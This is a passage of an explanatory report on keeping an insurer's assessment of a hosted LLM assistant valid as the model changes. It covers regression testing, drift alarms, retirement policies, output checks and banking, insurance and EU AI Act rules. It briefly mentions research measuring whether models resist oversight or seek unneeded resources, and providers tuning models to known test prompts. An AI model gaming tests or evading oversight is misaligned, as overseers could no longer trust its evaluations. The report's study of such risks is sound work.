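The insurer can reduce this work by putting the same questions to both versions. A regression set is a fixed collection of test inputs that engineers rerun after every change. Only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which version is better.

If the versions are equally good, each question whose result changed is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Suppose 12 results changed, with ten answers newly wrong and two newly right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Statisticians call this calculation an exact McNemar test.

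About 7,800 questions would be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% in the best case, where the new version repeats all the old failures and adds an equal number of new ones. More questions are needed if the failures are partly random, because the old ones then don't recur reliably.

#### Counting what changed

Staff don't have to mark every answer to see whether the assistant's decisions have shifted. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of requests with a different outcome after an update:

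D = number of requests whose outcome differs ÷ number of requests

For the insurer, the outcomes could be "covered", "not covered" and "referred to staff". A program can compare them if the assistant records its decision in a fixed format. Abbas and colleagues point out that a difference may be an improvement, so D shows which requests need inspection but doesn't count failures. D also doesn't register changes within an outcome, such as when the assistant still answers "covered" but now gives the wrong excess.

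D is rarely zero even if nothing has changed, because the assistant's answers vary. The insurer should therefore run the set twice in January to measure this variation. If 30 of 3,000 outcomes differ between the two January runs and 60 differ between January and March, something has probably changed. Staff can read those 60 pairs in a few hours, whereas marking all 3,000 new answers would take 150 hours.

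Comparing versions question by question also reveals new errors that an average score can hide. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. If an update fixes 30 answers and breaks 20, raising the number correct from 950 to 960 out of 1,000, the average improves, but customers who ask any of those 20 questions are worse off. The negative flip rate is 20 ÷ 950, or 2.1%.

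Sheng and Lu studied updates to open models with seven to nine billion weights. After one update, Qwen changed its answer about the loudest animal on Earth from the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, to the howler monkey. In the main comparison, the old versions each solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming problems, and each updated version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

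They also looked for warning signs that would identify such questions without marking the answers. A model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the probabilities had moved between the two versions were more useful for harder mathematics and programming. No measure was best for every task and every update. Negative flips weren't limited to the questions the old version had been least sure about, so the insurer shouldn't retest only those. Most of these measures also require access to the internals of both models, which a deployer of a closed model doesn't have.

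A change to the insurer's own document search can break answers in the same way. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced an older search program, BM25, with each of two newer ones and counted the questions for which the replacement no longer found the necessary evidence. In one collection, counting only the top search result, 226 questions failed only with the first replacement and 220 failed only with the second. These were different questions, so an insurer choosing between the two programs would need to know which one failed to find the clause about gradual leaks.

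#### Stating how small a change the test can detect

A test that finds no change in a model is informative only if it could have detected one. Kaplan addresses this in his October 2026 study of how training alters a model's dispositions, such as whether it accepts human oversight or seeks resources it doesn't need. He wrote 30 questions for each of these two dispositions and worded each question six ways. For harmful requests, he used 35 questions with one wording each.

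First he compared each model with itself. Forty pairs of samples about resource-seeking differed by 0.6 percentage points on average, and two pairs showed a statistically significant difference, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. He then calculated the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. It was about 3 to 11 percentage points for the two dispositions and 11 to 23 for harmful requests.

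Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better grader would hardly help, because the grader contributed only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. The same model also gave results up to about three points apart on different server instances, so a deployer should not treat a shift of that size as drift when the servers have changed too.

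A test this coarse could detect that an assistant had become much more likely to reveal private information, but not that its rate of wrong promises had risen from 0.1% to 0.2%.

Some changes are real but too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) lets the tester set a tolerance and raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds it. The strictest tolerance allowed for the difference made by changing Llama 3's sampling settings, and at that level the test flagged every retrained version. It flagged fewer at a wider tolerance. Larger shifts took fewer samples to detect. The insurer would have to choose a tolerance to suit the harm it is concerned about, because a small change in tone and a small change in promises of cover may have very different consequences.

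### An alarm first, then targeted tests

The insurer can use a cheap test to detect changes and save staff time for working out what they mean. If the model's API returns logprobs, the insurer can track those. Otherwise, it can monitor near-ties. If neither is possible, it can run a small part of its regression set every day and compare the outcomes.

Frequent checks produce many false alarms unless the insurer allows for them. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. At the average rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, only about one alarm in 22 would be real, even if the test caught every change, so staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

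One solution is to use a stricter threshold. For daily checks, a threshold of about 0.014% (5% divided by 365) keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% or less. A permutation test needs at least 7,300 shuffles to measure a p-value that small. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitored hourly, compared the latest 24 readings with the previous 24. They counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A rule this strict will miss some small changes.

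The insurer could also repeat the test after an alarm. With a 1% threshold, it would have three or four false alarms a year, but two independent tests in a row would both be wrong about once in 27 years. It should wait several hours before the second test, because unusual traffic on the host's servers could otherwise affect both.

Statisticians have studied the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and keeping false alarms rare for decades. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this work to language models by treating monitoring as a search for the moment of change. Chauvin and colleagues suggest one established method, the CUSUM chart, as a possible improvement. The chart keeps a running total of how far each reading exceeds its normal level and resets to zero if the total becomes negative, so a small but lasting shift eventually triggers an alarm.

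After a confirmed alarm, the insurer reruns the whole regression set through the complete assistant. Staff read the answers whose outcomes changed, along with a random sample of the others in case their details are now wrong. If several of the newly wrong answers concern gradual leaks, staff write more questions about such leaks.

Targeted testing can require far fewer tests than random testing. Suppose leak questions make up 1% of conversations and the assistant's failure rate on them rises from 1% to 10%. If nothing else changes, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.19%, and detecting that with random questions would take about 28,000 tests per version. With leak questions alone, about 100 per version would be enough. Even without old answers for comparison, the insurer could tell from around ten failures in 100 that it had a problem.

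If the insurer divides its questions into 20 categories and tests each at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm on average, so it must correct for the number of tests here too. In *RAGFlip*, a difference between the two search programs on financial questions had a p-value of 0.035, but correcting for five comparisons raised it to 0.11, too high to count as evidence. The insurer can settle a doubtful case by writing new questions for that category and testing it again.

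The deployer should also rerun the regression set on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, even without an alarm, because one-letter prompts never pass through its document search or policy lookup tool and may not trigger the host's filters.

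## How can an assessment stay valid when the model changes?

By the time an alarm shows that the insurer's assessment may be out of date, customers may already be getting worse answers. The insurer can prepare by keeping the same model for as long as possible, adding safeguards that limit the harm whatever the model writes, and deciding in advance which changes require which new tests. It will probably need all three, because providers retire models, safeguards miss some errors, and testing takes time.

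### Keeping the same model

A deployer pins a model by calling a fixed snapshot instead of an alias, but the filters and serving software around it can still change. Microsoft makes a stronger promise than most. Once it declares a model ready for production, it keeps the weights fixed, and it says security patches to the surrounding software don't affect outputs, though outsiders can't confirm this.

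Pinning a model snapshot is easy, but it works only until the seller retires that snapshot. The table compares the retirement rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Bedrock and DigitalOcean, a smaller host. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives Bedrock's rules for models launched since 7 September 2026. The Microsoft and Google Cloud rules date from May 2026.

| Seller | Notice before retirement | Earliest retirement | At the end |
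|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | No general promise | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | A date for each current model, about a year after launch | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, reminder 60 days before | Usually 18 months after launch | Automatic upgrade on standard deployments, unless the customer refuses it |
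| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | A date for some models | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer |
| Google Cloud | No fixed period; the date follows the next stable release | A date for some models | Requests fail |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days, adjustable for commercial models | No general promise | Requests fail |

Marking 3,000 test answers takes one person about four weeks. Sixty days' notice leaves roughly four more weeks to choose a replacement, adapt the prompt and fix any faults, but 14 days isn't long enough for one person to finish the marking.

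How long a model stays available depends as much on its age as on the notice period. Anthropic won't retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, so an insurer that adopts it in December 2026 can use it for at least nine months. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026, so Anthropic could retire it at any time with 60 days' notice.

Sellers may also give less notice than their policies suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots from its API three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement. A developer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". An older GPT-4o snapshot had received the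 full six months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

Automatic upgrades can also replace an assessed model with an untested one. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots on 31 March 2026, it moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a model from a later generation. Microsoft's customers can choose a setting that makes the deployment stop instead. The insurer should choose it, so that its own customers go back to staff rather than get answers from a model the assessment didn't cover.

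Some customers can pay to keep using a model for longer. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For models launched on Bedrock before September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a period of extended access at a higher price, which the developer sets. Barking Iguana, a software developer's blog, gives this price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each of the insurer's 200,000 conversations used 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, a year at those prices would cost $9,000, less than a tenth of the $100,000 the insurer expects to lose to wrong answers.

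Changing hosts can also extend access to a withdrawn model. Abraham and Bucknall report that Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic withdrew it from its own API, and one Cohere model for about eleven months longer. But a new host may use different filters or serving software, so the insurer would have to repeat at least some of its tests.

An assessment can also rely on settings and tools that the provider withdraws, even if the insurer keeps the same model snapshot. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026. The insurer should therefore keep its test questions and past results on its own systems.

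#### Running an open model

An insurer that runs an open-weight model on servers it controls decides when the weights, serving software and number format change, and no provider can retire its copy. The insurer can also use repeatable arithmetic, which most hosts don't offer.

The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size. If renting a GPU costs $2.50 an hour, running one all year costs about $22,000, and running a large model that needs eight costs about $175,000, not including the cost of maintenance staff. A small model may fit the budget but give more wrong answers.

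The insurer also becomes responsible for problems the host would otherwise handle. Security patches and replacement GPUs can change the model's arithmetic. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system near its capacity may respond to heavy demand by cutting the text it gives the model or switching off a check. The assistant could therefore perform worse during a flood, when customers need it most.

#### What contracts promise

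Standard contracts mostly give the customer a right to leave. In its Services Agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update "materially reduces" the functionality of its services. The customer then has five business days to give thirty days' written notice of termination, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' contracts. The insurer could hardly complete its tests in five days, and an update that makes the assistant more generous about gradual leaks might not count as reduced functionality.

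Other terms also leave the risk with the customer. According to ConductAtlas, AWS may change or discontinue any Bedrock model "at any time with notice". An older version of Anthropic's commercial terms makes the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its use and where they need human review.

A large insurer may be able to negotiate its contract with the model provider. The most useful terms would be a clause naming the model snapshot, a notice period longer than the insurer's testing takes, warning of changes to filters and routing, and time to run the old and new versions side by side. A small insurer may have to choose among the standard terms that providers offer.

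### Limiting what a worse model can do

The insurer can make its conclusion depend less on the model by controlling what happens to the model's output. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes letting a model reach its result by any route but accepting the result only if it passes an exit check. People set the check's conditions before the run, and the model can't change them.

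The check ignores differences that don't matter to the next step. Two results y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′), where π(y) stands for the properties of y that do matter. For the insurer, those properties might be the decision, the amount and the clause that supports it. "You're covered, less your $250 excess" and "We'll pay everything above $250" would then be equivalent.

Mandl and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that adds a check on bank account numbers to a payment program. The exit check accepts one version, rejects a second that works but uses a software library that isn't on the approved list, and accepts a third with different code from the first. But none of the conditions covers account numbers in lower-case letters, so two accepted versions could treat them differently. The insurer would have the same gap if its check covered the excess but not the rule about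 leaving a house empty.

How strict the check should be depends on whether the insurer can verify a result easily and undo its effects. The examples here apply their scheme to the insurer:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Can be undone** | Accept automatically: quoting the excess | Accept, then review a sample: advice on preventing frozen pipes |
| **Can't be undone** | Check strictly first: paying a fixed benefit | Require human approval or don't use a model: telling a customer to demolish a damaged wall |

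The scheme is conceptual, and Mandl and colleagues have not tested whether it makes real processes more stable. They cite experiments by Dhage in which several controls had mixed effects on repeatability when used alone. Most set-ups became fully repeatable only when software also checked the format of an agent's plan before the agent used any tool.

Limiting a model's permissions doesn't require anyone to judge its text. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, works on a separate branch of the code and can't approve or merge its own changes. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a customer-service assistant that may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check.

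A spending cap works in a similar way. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant approve emergency repairs up to $300 each and $3,000 a day in total. Even if an update makes the assistant approve every request, a fault that staff discover after a week can cost at most $21,000 in repairs. The insurer has to test that the cap works, but it can set this limit without estimating how often the assistant fails.

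#### A check that catches 95% of wrong statements

The assistant's promises of cover need a different safeguard, because the insurer wants it to make correct ones. Suppose ordinary software compares each statement about cover with the customer's policy records and blocks those that conflict. The number of wrong statements that still reach customers is

conversations × failure rate × (1 − share of failures caught)

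| Model's failure rate | No check | Check catches 95% | Check catches 90% | Check catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 400 |

If the check catches 95% of failures, the model's failure rate can rise tenfold to 1% and still leave only 100 cases a year, half the number the insurer tolerates. The yearly cost would be $50,000, compared with $1 million without the check.

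This holds only if the check still catches 95% of failures after the model changes. Suppose 190 of the old model's 200 wrong statements conflicted with a record, for example because the policy had lapsed. The check caught these and missed the other ten, which misread a clause in a way that no record could reveal. If the new model makes ten times as many errors of both kinds, the check still catches 95%. But if the total rises to 2,000 only because the model misreads more clauses, the check catches the same 190 and misses 1,810, which cost $905,000.

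The number of blocked statements gives a useful warning in the first case, where it jumps from about four a week to 37, but it doesn't change in the second case.

The insurer therefore has to retest the check with each new model. If the failure rate is 1%, the check must catch at least 90% of wrong statements to keep the total within 200. Staff could collect 200 wrong statements, taking as many as possible from the new model's real output, and require the check to miss no more than 12. A check that catches only 90% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, while one that catches 95% would pass about 80% of the time.

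A good check also makes retesting the model less work. If 300 new questions produce no failures before the check is applied, the insurer can rule out failure rates above about 1%. If the check catches at least 90% of failures, this supports the insurer's overall limit of 0.1%. Staff can mark 300 answers in 15 hours, instead of spending 150 hours on 3,000, although they also have to assemble the 200 wrong statements. The conclusion is a little weaker, because each of the two tests has its own 5% chance of passing something it shouldn't. It also fails if the 200 statements don't resemble the new model's errors.

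#### How well people catch a model's errors

If no rule can determine whether a statement is correct, staff can approve it before the customer sees it. But reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2010 review that found this tendency in both experts and novices. Later experiments with AI advice have found large effects.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

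Language models can mislead trained reviewers as well. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians a model's advice on six cases. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those given error-free advice.

Checking a policy clause may be easier than reading a scan, so these figures don't predict how well the insurer's staff would do. But if the staff caught half of the wrong drafts, a model with a 1% failure rate would still mislead 1,000 customers a year, five times the tolerated number. Staff may also stop looking closely when errors are rare. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who reads 100 drafts a day would see a wrong one about once every two working weeks.

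The insurer can measure this by slipping known errors into the queue. If staff approve one, the insurer removes it before it reaches a customer. For large claims, the insurer could have staff record their own decision before they see the assistant's. That takes longer, but it prevents the assistant's draft from influencing their decision.

Some firms have a second model give the approval instead. Mandl and colleagues point out that the check then varies too, and leave open when such a check can be reliable enough.

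### Deciding in advance what to retest

If staff choose the tests only after a change, they may be tempted to pick ones that let the assistant keep running. Abraham and Bucknall propose that rules for providers should name the triggers beforehand:

- **Capability trigger:** A change moves benchmark scores beyond a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked. The provider must evaluate the model again in full.
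- **Drift trigger:** Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, for example because the model follows a required format less often. The provider must update its documentation.
- **Component trigger:** The provider alters a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, router, tool, computing budget or tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It must disclose this within a fixed period, even if nobody has noticed a difference.

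The component trigger would help the insurer most, because it covers changes the insurer can't see and that might not set off its own alarms. No such duty exists yet, and Abraham and Bucknall, whose thresholds are only illustrations, expect providers to resist the cost and the loss of flexibility. They also warn that providers could tune their models to a known set of test prompts while behaviour elsewhere drifts, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting outside testers keep some of them secret.

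The insurer can write its own version without waiting for providers:

| Trigger | What to retest | Until the tests are finished |
|---|---|---|
| A new snapshot | 300 new questions, the 200 wrong statements and the regression set | Keep the old snapshot |
| A confirmed alarm with no announced change | The regression set, then topics where outcomes changed | Staff approve every promise of cover |
| A new system prompt or policy wording | The regression set and new questions about the edited parts | Hold back the new prompt, or have staff answer questions about the new wording |
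| A new tool or permission | The access limits, then whole tasks | Leave the tool switched off |
| Flood questions exceed 5% of conversations | The failure rate on flood questions | Staff answer them |

At the failure rates in the earlier flood example, the overall rate passes 0.1% when flood questions make up about 5.3% of the total.

Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on fresh questions as well as a permanent set. If staff have spent a year adjusting the prompt until the model passes the permanent set, their results on that set will overstate how well it performs. Organisations can automatically monitor one trigger for reassessment, the model's retirement date, because OpenAI and Microsoft both publish these dates through their APIs.

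#### Plans for changing medical devices

Medical-device regulation already has a formal version of this approach. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to its device, and the regulator reviews them along with the device itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out what a plan for AI software should contain in its final guidance of December 2024:

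1. A description of the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a modification without a new application, but only if the modification meets the criteria.

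Caption Guidance is an early example. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take usable ultrasound pictures of the heart by telling them how to move the probe. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and in its 2021 action plan for AI software it highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications.

The insurer can't copy the whole arrangement because, unlike a device manufacturer, a customer of a hosted model often doesn't decide when the product changes. But it can write such a plan for the changes it controls. The plan might allow a move to a newer snapshot from the same provider if the snapshot passes the tests in the table, but require a new assessment before the assistant may approve claims. Permission to adopt "any better model" would be too vague because it doesn't specify the change or the test.

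### Accounting for a decision nobody can re-run

Suppose the customer with the burst pipe complains two years later, when the provider has retired the model. The saved transcript shows what the assistant told her, but not why the insurer's system let the answer through. According to FINOS, poor versioning causes problems for audits, including the inability to trace past outputs.

Mandl and colleagues propose keeping a record of each run that links the starting information, the steps taken, the results of the checks and the accepted result. It also includes the conditions of the check and the model's configuration. For the insurer, that means saving:

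- the customer's message and her policy record as it stood that day
- the passages that the search found, with the version of each document
- the model's identifier, the host, the system prompt, the settings and the tool permissions
- every tool call and its result
- the outcome of each check, and the version of its rules
- the answer she received, and the name of anyone who approved it

The software should save the request it actually sent, since logged settings can be wrong, as Khatchadourian's were. At 50 kilobytes a conversation, a year's records take up only 10 gigabytes. The records contain medical and financial details, so the insurer has to restrict who can read them and decide when to delete them.

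With these records, an investigator can run the old rules on the saved answer and get the same result, because the check is ordinary software. If the check passed a wrong statement about an empty house, the investigator can see which condition was missing and search the other records for customers who received the same advice. Asking a newer model the same question would show only how that model answers it.

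The record holds only one of the answers the model might have given, so the insurer can't tell from it how likely the wrong answer was. After a serious complaint, the insurer should send the saved input to the same snapshot many times while it still can, and keep the results. It may lose access before the retirement date, because once a model's retirement period has begun, AWS can cut off existing Bedrock customers who leave the model unused for 15 days.

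## What do regulators and courts expect of deployers?

If the customer with the burst pipe complains to a regulator or goes to court, the insurer will have to defend its use of the assistant. None of the main rules requires it to reproduce the answer she received word for word. Regulators mostly want evidence that a system performs acceptably and that somebody is monitoring it, which the insurer can collect itself. They also expect firms to understand a supplier's model and keep up with changes to it, which depends on what the supplier will disclose.

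### US banking guidance

Banks used statistical models to set prices and approve loans long before language models existed, so their regulators have the most experience with model risk. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. According to ModelOp's *SR 11-7*, the guidance divided model validation into three parts: an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis.

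Outcomes analysis compares what a model predicted with what later happened. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank waits to see how many do. The 2011 guidance recommended judging the result against an expected range, so it already allowed for chance. The insurer could do the same by reviewing a random 20,000 of its yearly conversations. If 0.1% of conversations contained a wrong promise, it would expect to find 20, and about 19 times in 20 the count would be between 11 and 29. A count well above that range, such as 45, would call for an investigation.

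Conceptual soundness is much harder to show for a language model. A reviewer can ask whether it makes sense for a credit model to use income to predict repayment, but nobody can give a comparable reason why a hosted model interprets an exclusion as it does.

The guidance also relied on "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve described as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. At the insurer, people other than the staff who wrote the system prompt should therefore also mark the model's answers.

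On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

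The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* might not have covered an assistant like the insurer's anyway. It defines a model as a complex method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and an answer such as "your burst pipe is covered" doesn't seem to be one.

Despite the exclusion, the agencies' general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to banks' use of generative AI, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The agencies can also act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

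#### What a bank should know about a supplier's model

SR 26-2 has a separate section on suppliers of the models within its scope. The agencies accept that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a proprietary model, but still consider it sound practice to understand the model's design, development data and performance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) stresses that the principles apply even when the developer withholds information the bank has requested.

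*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by CRA, an economic consultancy that sells help with such work, describes understanding a supplier's model as a demanding requirement for small banks with little leverage over a large supplier. CRA writes that banks "must" have this understanding, which is stronger than the guidance. The agencies describe good practice but set no enforceable standard and don't require suppliers to answer banks' questions. A bank that can't learn how a model was developed can still monitor its results, compare it with other models and limit how it uses it.

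In April, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and so did CRA in July. The request would not itself create any rules, but agencies use answers to such requests to decide whether to write rules.

#### The OCC's framework for examiners

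In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses that term because an executive order in the autumn told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with it.

The OCC's framework addresses the insurer's problem more directly than SR 26-2 does. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their model checks to a system's non-determinism and its reliance on models that a third party updates continuously. Banks may set monitoring thresholds that allow for expected variability, and may monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. They may also reassess each use after a material change.

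The OCC (2026) wants the strictness of controls to depend on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. An examiner who followed this reasoning would worry more about the insurer's assistant once it can approve repairs than while it only answers questions.

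None of this binds the banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the document, but they will probably read it closely because it shows what an examiner may ask. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group published similar material for examiners in September, including questions, documents and risk tiers, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks.

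Banks have asked for more guidance. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) complained that supervisors applied the older guidance inconsistently, including to AI suppliers. The FSOC (2026), the council of US financial regulators, reports that participants at a government roundtable in April 2026 wanted industry standards, certification and validation practices that would work across complicated AI supply chains. A shared certificate would save each bank from asking the same few providers the same questions.

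### Rules for insurers, and for banks elsewhere

The hypothetical insurer answers to state insurance regulators, not to the banking agencies. Many states have adopted a model bulletin that the regulators' national association, the NAIC, published in December 2023, and it does not exempt generative AI. Regulators expect an insurer to keep a written programme for the AI it uses, test for drift, and investigate its suppliers. They also expect it to seek contract terms that give it audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators' inquiries, where these are appropriate and available. A small insurer on a provider's standard contract may be unable to get such terms.

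The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it can cover a system that writes text. A bank should make sure that a supplier's model has been validated as strictly as its own models, and should monitor the supplier's model using the bank's own results. It is hard for a bank to get this assurance about a hosted language model, because no provider has validated its model on the bank's documents and customers.

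Canada's regulator defines models more broadly. Its guideline E-23, according to CRA, covers essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output, including machine learning that nobody can inspect.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has the most practical answer to suppliers that don't disclose how they built their models. Its 2024 paper on how banks manage AI models described "compensatory testing", in which a bank that lacks this information does more testing of its own. It also described contracts with performance guarantees and audit rights, and plans in case a supplier withdraws support. In November 2025 the regulator proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions, including insurers, that would cover generative AI and AI agents. They would require an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls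 over testing, suppliers and changes.

The insurer could meet most of Singapore's proposals with the tests it has already planned. Regulators there accept evidence about a model's behaviour in place of evidence about its design, which suits a deployer that has plenty of behavioural evidence but almost no information about the design.

### The EU AI Act

Unlike most guidance for banks, the EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest rules cover uses it classes as high-risk. In insurance, these are risk assessment and pricing for individuals' life and health cover. An assistant that answers questions about burst pipes falls outside that category. If the insurer used a similar system to price health policies for European customers, most of the Act's duties would apply.

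Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. Logs kept for only six months would be gone by the time a complaint arrived after two years, so the insurer would still want the fuller, longer-lasting records described earlier.

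Article 27 requires some deployers, including those that price life and health insurance, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. They must state how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may harm and in what way, and what they will do if the harm happens. If any of this changes, they must update the assessment. The assessment resembles the insurer's risk claim about its assistant, which also covered a stated harm, use and period, but the Act does not require a numerical failure rate.

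#### What the supplier owes

Article 13 gives deployers a right to much of the information they lack. The instructions for a high-risk system must state its accuracy, how the supplier measured it, and the circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe any changes the supplier planned in advance and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates.

But the article works best for a firm that buys a finished product. Under the Act, whoever puts a system into service under their own name is its "provider", even if another company built the model inside it. An insurer that builds a health-pricing system on a hosted model would therefore be both provider and deployer, and would have to write its own instructions.

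Since August 2025, the company behind the hosted model has had separate duties. It must provide documentation to firms that build on the model, covering its capabilities and limits, intended tasks, release date and some information about its training data. This documentation need not include a failure rate for any particular use. Developers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluation results in detail for the EU's AI Office, but not for customers.

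Article 25 may be more useful to the insurer. It requires a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help it will give the firm that builds the system. The insurer could use this to ask which snapshot was tested and to request notice when filters change. A provider could reply that the law mentions neither, and the text leaves room for that argument.

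#### When a change requires a new assessment

A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets those requirements. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if its provider set them out in the original assessment. Change control plans for medical devices work in a similar way.

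The definition covers the change and its effects, no matter who makes the change. If the host of the insurer's health-pricing system altered a filter and the system's accuracy collapsed, the insurer could be running a substantially modified system without knowing it. The law doesn't excuse the insurer from finding out, so a system like this would need the alarms and regression tests that a cautious deployer would run anyway.

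None of these duties requires repeatability. The nearest requirement is in Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. A system can meet that standard even if it phrases its answers differently each time, provided its error rate is stable. If its answers get worse over time, it may not meet the standard, even if repeating a question within any given month always produces the same answer.

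The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 7 May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them, and CRA gives the new date for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing as 2 December 2027. When CRA wrote in July, the agreement had not yet been formally adopted, but CRA expected it to be.

### Voluntary standards

Deployers outside these regimes often turn to standards. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends regularly monitoring third-party AI, including pre-trained models that a firm has built into its own products. It also recommends having a fallback in case high-risk third-party systems fail. The insurer's fallback is to send customers back to its staff.

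ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, and to allocate responsibilities between itself and its suppliers. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people, including when to repeat the assessment. An auditor can certify an organisation under 42001 but not under 42005. The insurer can learn from a provider's certificate that the provider has procedures for managing AI, but not how often the model misreads a policy.

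### Who pays for a wrong answer

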